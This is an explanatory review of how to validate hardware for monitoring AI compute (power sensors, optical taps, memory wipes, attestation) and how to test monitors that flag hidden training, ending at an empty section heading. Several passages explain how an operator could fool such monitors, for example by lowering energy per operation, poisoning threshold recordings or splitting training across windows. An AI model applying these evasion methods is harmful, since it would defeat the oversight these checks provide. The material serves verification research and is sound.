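# Validating compute-monitoring and verification hardware before deployment

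## What are these devices, and what can be wrong with them?

Compute monitoring means measuring what AI computers do, so that an outside party can check claims about their use. Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips draw power, send data over cables and sit in known buildings, and devices can measure or check each of these. Researchers have therefore proposed that agreements on AI, whether between rival states or between a regulator and a company, should rely partly on monitoring hardware. Validation means checking that such hardware does its intended job in its intended setting before anyone relies on it.

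The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover owns or runs the monitored computers and makes claims about their use, which the verifier checks. A typical claim would be that a cluster ran only declared workloads in a given month. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to act as one machine. A workload is a job the cluster runs, such as training a model or using a trained model to answer users' requests (inference). The prover declares a workload by reporting it to the verifier, ideally in a form that keeps the model and the data secret.

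### What the verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's task into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared work really ran as declared.
- 1.B: the declared work obeyed the rules.
- 2.A: the declared clusters did no large-scale work outside the declarations.
- 2.B: the prover has no large clusters that it never declared.

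The claim about the cluster falls mainly under 2.A. It also depends on 1.A, because a prover could declare jobs that never ran and use the time for something else. A prover who wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a regime detects violations only about as well as its weakest subgoal does. For example, an excellent power meter in one building doesn't help the verifier detect computing in a second building it doesn't know about.

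Baker and colleagues group the possible mechanisms into six layers: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle cover all four subgoals by itself. Only the chip features, taps and sensors need validating as devices. Baker and colleagues expect all three to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

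How much of this hardware an agreement needs depends on what it regulates. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources toward a common goal, and also agreements to share AI knowledge or chips if the sender can accept the risk of misuse. In their view, states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, joint detection of AI emergencies might become verifiable, while detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify. One scheme they consider workable for data centres would need narrow-purpose verification hardware inside them, plus a separate facility that both sides have verified and that can run checks without exposing secrets.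 Somebody still has to build and test this equipment, so their conclusion about data centres is a forecast.

### The devices

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so what it captures depends on where it is placed. Connections between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes a second over fairly open, modular equipment. Links between individual chips carry terabytes a second, often over proprietary connections packaged with the chip. Baker and colleagues think that tapping these links would require redesigned hardware. Even at the slower rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it has to sample or process the data as it passes. It misses everything that stays inside a server, and it cannot read encrypted traffic if the prover withholds the keys. A tap at the outer edge of a data centre captures still less. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without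 Mutually Trusted Processors*, a proposal for a gateway that needs no chip trusted by both parties, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out that a tap there makes it harder to get the results of hidden workloads out but does not directly prevent the workloads.

Analog sensors measure a physical quantity such as power draw, heat or radio emission. They can sit entirely outside the chip, so the readings never pass through silicon or software that the prover controls. However, very different computations can produce the same reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) expresses power as $P = rF + P_0$, where $F$ is the rate of arithmetic operations, $r$ is the energy used per operation, and $P_0$ is overhead such as idling and cooling. A meter measures only $P$. The prover controls everything on the right-hand side, and can reduce $r$ by choosing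 a lower voltage or a number format that needs less energy. So a prover could do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work, leaving the total unchanged.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the possible ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs and, assuming a perfect meter throughout, calculated how much hidden work a power reading fails to exclude. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do in its declared format over the whole period (more than 1 is possible because hidden work can use a faster format). Real hardware may not reach this cautious upper bound, but a schedule built to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

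Memory checks look at what a chip is holding. One version saves a snapshot of the memory and compares it with what the declared workload should have put there. In another, the device uploads random data, ideally enough to fill the whole memory, and then requests it back. A cluster that returns the data had little room for anything else at that moment. Neither version covers the time between checks, and the second works only if the verifier knows how much memory the machine really has.

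Attestation modules are parts of the chip, or small chips beside it, that sign statements about the hardware's identity and the software it runs. They usually depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key that the prover cannot read. Because they work from inside, they offer the most detailed view of any device here. But they belong to the prover, and if the key leaks or the chip has a flaw, a false statement can carry a valid signature. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 broke a highly certified Intel security module with a laptop. Even a sound signature doesn't show which data in memory is a model if the prover disguises it as something harmless. Counting operations on the chip has similar problems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters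 for this, but firmware can access them and their designers built them for debugging. He judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development.

Sealed enclosures surround a chip or a whole server. If someone tampers with them, some leave a visible trace and others would destroy the chip. From an enclosure alone, a verifier can learn only whether someone has opened or pierced it, not what the chip is computing, and an inspector must check a tamper-evident seal in person to learn even that. Some proposals put a "guarantee processor" inside the enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Ansari regards this processor as easier to harden than thousands of small blocks spread over the chip, but also as a single point of failure.

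Location checks test where a chip is. Servers at known places send it a challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply puts an upper limit on the distance. The chip signs the reply with its private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies that key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else. A location check doesn't show what the chip computes. It belongs to subgoal 2.B, and for the claim about the cluster it establishes only that the chips are where the prover's list says they are.

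### Capturing evidence and evaluating it

These devices capture evidence that something else has to evaluate. Cankaya and colleagues describe a four-stage pipeline in which their gateway only captures evidence and passes it on safely. Later stages replay the recorded inputs and outputs to check whether they match, then judge whether the computation was lawful.

A commitment usually connects the two halves. The device runs the captured data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly construct other data that gives the same string. The verifier keeps the string, learning nothing useful from it, while the prover keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick a string and demand that the matching data go to a secured facility, which computes the hash again. If the prover has altered the data, the new hash won't match the verifier's string.

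The verifier doesn't need to challenge every record. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random challenges find at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges catch misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% confidence. This probability doesn't depend on the volume of traffic. The formula assumes that the tap captured everything and that a challenge always exposes a false record.

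A matching hash proves that the prover has kept the data unchanged since capture, but not that the data came from the declared workload. To check that, verifiers can use recomputation, in which trusted machines rerun a random piece of the declared work, such as the stretch between two saved stages of a training run, and compare the results. The comparison needs a tolerance because chips and their timing vary, so honest reruns can differ slightly. A prover might also construct records that pass the rerun without having done the work, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to rule out such fakes. They also list as unsolved the problem of showing from a cluster's recorded traffic that it ran only the claimed workload. A tap could therefore pass every test as a recorder while the claim about the cluster remained unproven.

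Validating a device is different from using it to verify compliance, though the two are easily confused. In verification, the verifier assumes the device works and uses it to learn what the prover did. In validation, the tester decides what the computer runs, and so can check the device's report against a known ground truth. Ordinary operation provides no such ground truth, because a month without alarms could mean either that the prover is honest or that the sensor is dead.

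### Four ways to fail

A device can mislead the verifier through a design error, a random fault, a configuration error or deliberate tampering.

A device has a design error when it works exactly as its makers intended but what they intended was wrong. For example, a power meter may measure perfectly yet be unable to rule out a machine's worth of hidden work. Every unit of that design has the same defect, so testing a thousand units reveals no more about it than testing one.

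A random fault occurs when a part breaks or drifts without anyone intending it. Statistical testing helps with this kind of fault, because running enough units for enough hours gives a failure rate.

A configuration error is a mistake in setting up, connecting or installing a device that is not itself defective. The error is specific to one site, so a laboratory test of the same model will not reveal it.

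Someone who deliberately tampers with a device may know about the test and make the device behave well while it lasts, so a failure rate from past tests predicts little. The prover is not the only party who might tamper. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, which gives the prover a reason to distrust the verifier's equipment.

A test for one kind of failure can reveal little about the others, as one small device illustrates. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe (a coil around the supply cable) to an Nvidia H200 GPU. He recorded the permitted work, which was inference and idling, and fitted a model that flags any five-second window unlike those recordings. Then he tried to hide training from it. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training slipped in between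 stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The design worked in this test, though the test covered only one GPU and one small model, and did not include an operator who adapts to the detector.

Setup errors can also make the monitor fail, even if the coil is unchanged. The monitor needs two sets of recordings, one to train it on permitted work and one to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included only the token-generating part of inference in both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. That makes the monitor useless, but somebody would notice the error. When he left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the idle recordings raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarm on declared work. This happened without any cheating,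 on the same hardware and test-day recordings that had just given a perfect score.

A verifier can catch this silent failure by running some training on purpose and checking whether the monitor flags it. In this test, the working monitor flagged all of the undisguised training, and the misconfigured one flagged 0.17%. But the same check fails against tampering. Kimpson simulated an operator who trains secretly while the verifier is recording the threshold set. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 honest ones reduced detection of the best-hidden training run to zero. Undisguised training still set off the alarm more than 99.66% of the time, so a verifier who ran the check would have concluded that the monitor was working. The simulated operator interfered only with the recordings, since the study assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe.

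The study did not cover random faults, and it is not obvious how this monitor would respond to one. A coil that slipped off its cable would record little except noise. The monitor might raise an alarm, or it might misclassify the signal as idling, which is permitted and draws only a small current. Removing the coil and observing the monitor's response would show which happens.

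## How accurate and reliable are the devices on the test bench?

Removing Kimpson's coil from its cable would be a crude bench test. More often, the tester supplies a known current, sends a counted number of data packets or fills a memory of known size, then checks how far off the device's reading is.

Bias is an error that stays the same from one measurement to the next, as when a meter always reads 3% high. Random error varies unpredictably between measurements. If a meter has a bias $b$ and a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent readings is off by $b$, give or take $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. More readings therefore shrink the random part but not the bias, which the tester can find only by comparing the meter with a more accurate one. Drift is a bias that changes over time, for example as a part warms up or ages, so a correction that was right in January may be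 wrong by June.

The sampling rate is the number of readings a device takes per second. If it is too low, the device can miss short events even if each reading is accurate. Mean time between failures is the total operating time of a group of devices divided by the number of failures among them.

### Power sensors

The sensors built into Nvidia's GPUs have had unusually thorough bench tests. A verifier couldn't rely on these sensors alone, because the prover controls the chip and the software that report the reading. But the tests show that many kinds of error can go unnoticed in a device that people already use.

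In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They took power readings with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with Nvidia's driver. Their test program switched each GPU between heavy work and idling at chosen intervals, so they knew when the power should rise and fall. For the 20 GPUs they could physically access, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the card and recorded its readings 5,000 times a second.

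Nvidia's documentation listed the power readings as accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the power. It was mostly within 5%, which is up to 35 W on a 700 W chip. On any one card, the sensor's readings rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the external meter's, but the slope was slightly wrong and differed between cards of the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to small variations in the resistor that the sensor uses to measure current. Each card therefore has a consistent bias, but across a large fleet these biases resemble random error.

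This difference matters at the scale of a data centre. Suppose a site draws 10 MW and each GPU, with its share of the other equipment, accounts for 1.4 kW, so the site has about 7,100 GPUs. If the verifier relies on one meter at the main supply, a 5% error leaves 500 kW unexplained, enough for about 350 GPUs. If each GPU instead has its own sensor with an independent error of typically 5%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about $0.05 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} \times \sqrt{7{,}100} \approx 6$ kW, or four GPUs. Yang and colleagues warn that the errors may not cancel, because a batch of resistors could all be off in the same direction, or a prover could run hidden work on the cards whose sensors read low.

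The external meter also had errors, and its makers rate it as accurate to within 0.1 volts and 0.5 amps. At 12 volts and 12.5 amps, which Yang and colleagues give as a normal operating point, these tolerances allow a combined error of almost 5% in measured power, as large as the error they found in the GPUs. The percentage shrinks at higher power. Because all of these cards ran on the same test bench, the differences between them are better established than the absolute size of the error.

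The more surprising result concerned time. Many of the sensors measure for only part of each interval between readings:

| GPU | New reading every | Each reading averages over | Share of run time sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Other Ampere cards, Ada Lovelace | 100 ms | 100 ms or 1 s, depending on driver and setting | 100% |
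| H100, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

Sampling only a quarter of the time makes no difference for a steady load, because the power draw is the same the rest of the time, but it can make a large difference for an uneven load. On an A100, readings for the same piece of work ranged from 80 W to 200 W, depending on which part of it fell within the 25-millisecond sample. When the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the typical error in measured energy reached 30%.

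Yang and colleagues reduced these errors by repeating each program many times, inserting short delays so that different parts of it fell within the sampled window, and discarding the start of each run. Across nine ordinary workloads, this lowered the average energy error from 39% to 5%. But the tester must control the workload, which a verifier monitoring someone else's cluster cannot do, and a prover may have reason to make the load uneven. Yang and colleagues found no way to synchronise a program with the window, so hiding work between samples would be harder.

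Power readings can also be mislabelled. The GH200 combines a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU) in one package. Yang and colleagues ran workloads on each part separately and found that the reading labelled as instant GPU power also included the CPU's power, and probably the memory's.

The software that collects the readings can add its own errors. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a server with four H100s to a calibrated laboratory meter and trained 500 neural networks on one of the GPUs. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), they compared the meter's energy measurement with the energy they calculated from nvidia-smi readings. The correlation was only 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern. They had requested 10 readings a second, and epochs lasted about 12 seconds on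 average, but in 39% of epochs the software delivered 10 readings or fewer.

In a smaller follow-up that read the same kind of sensor directly through NVML, the software library underneath nvidia-smi, the correlation rose to 0.99. Over complete training runs, both methods reached 0.99, so a tester who checked only the totals would have missed the fault. This matters if the verifier wants to detect an hour of hidden work in a month of declared work.

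The laboratory meter was accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range. If a meter on the 10 MW site were as good, the unexplained power would fall from 500 kW to about 11 kW, or eight GPUs. However, a meter outside the server measures everything inside it, and the power used by the other parts is hard to subtract. When Kocher and colleagues subtracted the GPU, CPU and memory power reported by internal sensors from the server's total, the remainder was 783 W at idle but 941 W under a heavy CPU and memory load. Predicting a whole system's energy from GPU readings alone is no easier. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports errors of 28% to 44%. Better calibration wouldn't solve this problem, because the external meter and the internal sensors measure different things.

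An outside meter can also reveal activity that a GPU sensor misses. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compares the built-in sensor of an RTX 5080, a desktop card from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with a smart plug at the wall. The wall reading was 68 to 80 W above the GPU reading for ordinary work, but 180 to 230 W above it for some attempts to disguise training, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. Without those attempts, the 13,571 paired readings fit a line on which wall power is 0.97 times GPU power plus 76 W. The slope should be above 1, because power supplies waste some electricity and each extra watt at the GPU should therefore add more than a watt at the wall. Either the GPU sensor reads high or the plug reads low, and a household plug isn't accurate enough to show which.

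There is less evidence for the newest data-centre chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports power figures for Nvidia's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 W and 1,100 W. The figures come from the built-in sensor on one GPU in each eight-GPU server, and rest on an unchecked assumption that the other seven draw about as much. The study measures the chips' efficiency rather than the sensors' accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the sampling gaps that Yang and colleagues found on the H100 persist on these chips.

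Random error appears to be a smaller problem than bias in individual sensors. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) covers six GPU models and reports four measurements of each workload, taken at widely separated times. The repeats typically varied by 0.2% to 1.7% of the average power, well below the 5% bias that an individual card can have. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) does report that the baseline reading drifts from one running program to the next, so its tests compare programs back to back in a single session. A verifier would therefore gain more from calibrating each sensor individually, and repeating the calibration from time to time, than from averaging more readings.

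Even perfect calibration would have a limited effect on how much hidden work a power reading can rule out. Kimpson and colleagues had no published accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so they allowed for a 5% error. That allowance accounted for 8 W of the 41 W uncertainty in the GPU's idle power. The other 33 W came from real differences between idle states, such as whether the GPU had just finished heavy work.

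### Network taps

Links between racks usually run over optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light. A passive optical tap splits the light, sending part of it on to its destination and the rest to a recorder. The tap needs no power and adds no processing to the live link, but it dims the link's signal.

Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). If a fraction $f$ of the light continues along a path, the loss on that path is $-10\log_{10} f$, and the losses along a path simply add up. An even split costs each side 3 dB:

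| Split (live link / recorder) | Loss on the live link | Loss on the recorder's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.5 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.5 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.2 dB | 13.0 dB |

The link budget is the total loss a link can tolerate before the receiver cannot read the signal. Corning's *Network Performance* (2024) gives the limits for a common type of 400-gigabit transceiver, the module that converts between electrical signals and light. It must transmit at −2.9 dBm or more (dBm measures absolute power, with zero at one milliwatt), and its receiver must work down to −5.9 dBm. The standard therefore guarantees a link budget of only 3 dB, and splitting the light 50/50 uses all of it.

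A 70/30 split can fit within the guaranteed budget, but only if the link has few connectors. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) allows up to 0.3 dB for imperfections in the splitter and its joints, which brings the loss from the split to about 1.85 dB, and estimates a further 0.35 dB for each connector and 0.4 dB for each kilometre of fibre. A direct 500-metre cable with two connectors would add 0.9 dB and just fit within the budget. With four connectors, as in a layout with patch panels, the cable would add 1.6 dB and exceed it. Cankaya recommends diverting only 5% or 10% of the light.

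Corning's own bench tests look much more favourable. Its engineers put a 50/50 tap into links with several kinds of 400-gigabit transceiver, then dimmed the light until the link failed. All 13 listed results were passes. The tap and fibre reduced the signal by 4.0 to 7.0 dB, and the links could still lose another 4.3 to 9.1 dB before failing. One receiver worked without bit errors at −11 dBm, far below the level that the standard requires.

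These results are compatible with Cankaya's calculation, because the standard describes the worst transceiver a manufacturer may sell and Corning tested real ones that performed better. Corning, which also sells taps, notes that connectors in a real building would add losses. More importantly, a large data centre has many thousands of links, and how often something fails depends on the weakest ones. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which most links received plenty of light but a long tail received far less, and a short test of 13 transceivers provides little information about that tail. He expects even the 0.5 dB loss from a 90/10 tap to increase the failure rate measurably across such a fleet, especially as lasers age.

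A tap that takes less light from the live link gives the recorder a fainter copy. With typical transmitters, a 90/10 split leaves the recorder between −10 and −7 dBm. Cankaya compares this with a published laboratory receiver that works down to −9.7 dBm at 56 billion symbols a second on each lane. Depending on the transmitter, the copy would range from slightly too faint for that receiver to comfortably readable.

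The best ordinary receiver that Cankaya found needs a signal of −4.8 dBm at 112 billion symbols a second, the speed for the coming generation of 1.6-terabit links. The same copy from the tap would be 2 to 5 dB too faint for it. More sensitive detectors and optical amplifiers exist, but nobody has yet settled whether the tap will need an amplifier, or whether the amplified signal would be clean enough to read. These figures also come from tests of separate receivers, so measuring a tap at this speed would require running the live link and the recorder together and counting the errors on both.

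Not every link allows passive splitting. Cankaya doesn't expect it to work at high speeds on multimode fibre, a wider type used for some short links. Copper cables need an active device that receives and resends the signal, which adds a delay of about 60 nanoseconds at each point. This gap in coverage is growing because manufacturers increasingly connect all the chips in a rack with copper.

A tap that can read the signal may still suffer packet loss, which means its recorder fails to capture some of the packets into which a network divides its traffic. This often happens because the recorder can't process them fast enough. A full 400-gigabit link carries about 33 million packets of 1,500 bytes each second, so a recorder that misses one in a million loses nearly three million a day. At that rate, a tap that computes one hash over a one-gigabyte transfer (about 670,000 packets) has a 49% chance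 of missing at least one of them. The hash would then be wrong, and an honest prover would fail the check. A bench test should therefore send numbered packets at the link's full speed, including the smallest packets, and count how many the recorder misses. Cankaya lists commercial recorders whose manufacturers claim zero loss at up to two 200-gigabit links, but the finished tap should still be tested this way.

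The hashing seems manageable. Cankaya's design uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. One hashing circuit handles about 34 gigabits a second, so 12 in parallel can keep up with a 400-gigabit link. They would occupy about 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000, and reading the packet headers would take another 5% to 10%. Because each hash has to process its data in order, the 12 circuits can work in parallel only if the tap divides the traffic into separate pieces. The prover must also be able to reproduce that division later. If a hash covers a packet header that the prover didn't store, nobody can recompute it. Cankaya assembled these figures from published tests of the components, and a finished tap would have to achieve them all at once.

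His cost estimates depend on where the tap is placed. Traffic at the outer edge of a data centre is light because it consists mostly of requests and answers. He calculates that 256 GPUs generating text at full capacity would send out only 0.77 gigabits a second. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, he multiplied the expected traffic by 100 as a safety margin and estimated that the FPGAs and transceivers would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the cost of the site.

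Cankaya estimates that taps on the data centre's storage network would account for 0.3% to 0.5% of the total cost, and taps on the optical links between computing units for 0.2% to 1.5%. The 0.2% option would use a switch to connect one link in 256 to the recorder at a time, capturing about 0.01% of the traffic at random. All these cost estimates cover only materials, not the physical security that would stop a prover from routing a cable around the tap.

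### Memory wipes

A memory wipe checks that a machine has kept nothing from its previous work by filling the whole machine with known data. In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design (2026) tested how long this takes.

Sending the data over a network would be slow. By Amodo's estimate, the 500 terabytes in a full rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead had the machine compute the data from a short starting value. Each memory location $n$ receives a label

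$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the locations whose labels it builds on, and $\|$ means joining the pieces together. The verifier has the same starting value, so it can compute the correct labels for the locations it plans to check.

Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for labels from random locations and allows only a short time for each reply. The time limit is meant to stop a cheating prover from keeping secret data in part of the memory, discarding the labels that belonged there, and recomputing each one on request. Let $q$ be the number of hashes the prover can compute before time runs out, and $\gamma$ the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing label. The wipe is secure against this attack if $q < \gamma$.

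That condition makes filling the memory slow, because the machine must discard labels that are easy to rebuild. Amodo calculated that filling 130 GiB would take 4.4 billion suitable labels, and that producing them would require computing 9.1 trillion. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, this would take 61 hours. Amodo therefore divided the memory into smaller blocks, each with its own set of labels. Smaller blocks reduce the discarded work, but they also lower $\gamma$, so the security condition limits how small they can be.

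For the main memory, Amodo assumed that a request and its reply take one millisecond. The processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo set $\gamma$ to the next power of two, 65,536. A prover whose hardware computed this hash 1.6 times as fast could therefore rebuild a label before the deadline. To keep the GPU from helping the CPU, Amodo gave each a hash function that runs slowly on the other.

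Amodo considers one millisecond generous, since reading the memory takes about 100 billionths of a second and fast network equipment adds only millionths of a second. If measurements confirmed this, the verifier could shorten the deadline and gain a larger margin. In a full millisecond, however, a machine could use the same fast network to fetch a missing label from its neighbour. To prevent this, the verifier would have to disconnect the machines or, as Amodo proposes, wipe them all at once.

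The first experiment used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. Running a stripped-down operating system, it wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached solid-state drive. It could not wipe the memory that held the running system without crashing. Amodo then ran the method on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. Extrapolating from the results, the method would take 43 minutes on the memory of a GB200 compute tray, a unit of Nvidia's later rack-sized systems. Amodo expects less than 1 GiB to remain unwiped. One GiB can hold a model with about 500 million parameters at two bytes each.

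The 43 minutes do not include the disks. Amodo tested a one-terabyte drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive reached that speed at first, but slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second once its fast cache filled, after about 12 GiB. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, instead of the four minutes that the advertised speed implies. A three-second bench test would have measured the advertised speed, which is more than 20 times the speed the drive could sustain. Amodo estimates that filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

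These times determine how often a verifier could reasonably demand a wipe. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the prover's computing time if it lasted 43 minutes, and 14% if it lasted 24 hours. Both figures exclude the time needed to answer the challenges and reinstall the system.

Amodo has also published a correction. The original post left out part of the requirement to use only labels that are hard to rebuild, so its calculation of the wiping time was wrong. Amodo's experiments measured only the speed of honest wiping, which would not have exposed the mistake because an honest machine returns the right labels whether or not they are hard to rebuild. Testing the security condition would require building a cheating prover that discards labels and tries to recompute them in time.

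### Reliability

A device that passes every accuracy test can still break, and in a large deployment failures are frequent. Suppose each monitor has a mean time between failures of 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years. If a data centre has 10,000 of them and they fail independently at a constant rate, one fails every $200{,}000/10{,}000 = 20$ hours on average, or about 36 in a 30-day month. A verifier who treated every silent device as a violation would raise about 36 false alarms a month against an honest prover.

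Testers can check a claimed mean time to failure of 200,000 hours (about 23 years) without waiting that long, because they can run many devices at once. To show with 95% confidence that the mean is at least 200,000 hours, they need about 600,000 device-hours without a failure. That would take 250 days with 100 devices or 25 days with 1,000, but a 25-day test would not show whether parts wear out after several years.

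For tasks that a device either completes or fails, such as starting up correctly or flagging a known violation, the arithmetic is the same as for random challenges to a prover's records: a device with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the tester needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which means 299 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, the total required rises to 473. For a limit of 0.1% the tester needs 2,995 clean trials. By the same formula, Corning's 13 passes would rule out only a failure probability above about 21%, even if the company had picked the transceivers at random.

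The trials also have to resemble the intended use. Repeating a test 299 times on one unit shows how consistently that unit works, but not how many other units have a bad resistor or a weak laser. Testing 299 units at room temperature doesn't show how they behave in a hot rack.

The tester must also decide what counts as a failure. Cankaya notes that Meta's engineers proposed counting interruptions per year as well as broken parts, because even a brief link dropout can disrupt a training job spread over many GPUs. If mean time between failures counted only broken parts, it would not reflect weekly dropouts caused by a tap that never broke, even though operators would want that tap removed.

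## What can simulated inputs show, and where do they mislead?

A bench test can show that a meter measures current correctly or that a tap copies every packet, but not whether the complete monitor, including the software that interprets the readings, correctly identifies what the computers did. To find out, testers feed the monitor inputs for which they already know the right answer.

### Kinds of simulated input

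The simplest method is a known-answer test, in which the tester supplies an input that has only one correct output. It suits a tap that computes hashes, because the US standards agency NIST publishes sample inputs and their correct results for common hash functions. One wrong result proves that something is broken, but a pass shows only that the tap handles the listed inputs correctly. A circuit that mishandles packets of an unusual length will pass if the list has none of that length.

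Replayed traffic is a recording of real operation that the tester plays back into the device. It contains irregularities that tidy samples lack, and the tester can play the same recording to two devices and compare them. But often nobody knows for certain what produced every part of the recording, so the tester may have to assume that the recorded period was lawful. A recording also can't react, so if a tap loses a packet, the recording won't send it again as the sender on a live link might.

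With a synthetic workload, the tester chooses and runs the program, so they know what the computer was doing at every moment. The tester can also skip the computer and generate the sensor readings from a mathematical model. This makes it practical to run thousands of tests, but any mistake in the model carries over into the results.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, for example by dropping packets, flipping bits in memory or unplugging a sensor, to see whether the monitor reports it. It tests only the faults the tester thought of.

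A planted violation is forbidden work that someone runs by arrangement on a monitored machine to test the monitoring, such as an hour of training on a GPU declared for inference. In Kimpson's simulation, tampering raised the detection threshold, but this check failed to expose it because ordinary training differed so much from the permitted work that it still exceeded the threshold. He therefore recommends planting violations that resemble permitted work as closely as real hidden work would.

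### Testing a monitor that must tell training from inference

To test a monitor that reads a GPU's current and flags training, a verifier first has to choose the workloads. The training runs should cover models of different sizes, and both full training and methods that use less compute by changing only part of a model. The permitted work should include generating text, reading prompts, idling and some computing unrelated to AI. Leaving out one of these workloads can ruin the monitor, as it did when Kimpson omitted idling.

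The tester then cuts the recordings into windows of a few seconds and labels each one. Some windows contain both kinds of work. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it held at least one complete optimiser step, the point in each training cycle at which the model's weights change. He excluded windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. This rule is reasonable for scoring, but an operator may deliberately create these ambiguous windows. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari describe a disguise that places four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training fills only 40% of each.

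Next, the tester sets some recordings aside while building the monitor and uses them only to score it. Neighbouring windows from one run are nearly identical, so dividing windows at random would score the monitor on near-copies of the data used to build it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore kept all windows from a run together. A harder test holds out every recording of one model, one type of GPU, one disguise or one day. Kimpson built small monitors from about four minutes of text generation each. On average, they flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

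The results might look like this. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment:

| What the GPU was doing | Windows | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| Training, disguise used in building the monitor | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Training, disguise held out | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Inference | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| Other permitted work | 300 | 6 | 294 |

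The monitor missed 100 of 1,000 training windows and flagged 20 of 1,000 lawful ones, which gives a miss rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and an accuracy of 94%. But the overall miss rate depends on the mix of workloads the tester chose. The monitor missed 40% of the training windows that used the held-out disguise, and a prover who wanted to cheat would look for a disguise like that one.

The proportion of training in the test also affects how trustworthy the flags appear. If a share $\pi$ of windows contains training, the miss rate is $m$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

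$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When half of the windows contain training, as in the table, 98% of the monitor's flags are correct. If only one window in a thousand contains training when the monitor is in use, 4% of its flags are correct.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. If each window independently had a 2% chance of a false flag, a given group of five would contain three or more false flags about once in 13,000 times. But in practice false flags tend to cluster, because an unusual but permitted job can last for many windows. The tester therefore has to run the alarm rule on long recordings instead of calculating its effect from single windows.

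### What the workload experiments have found

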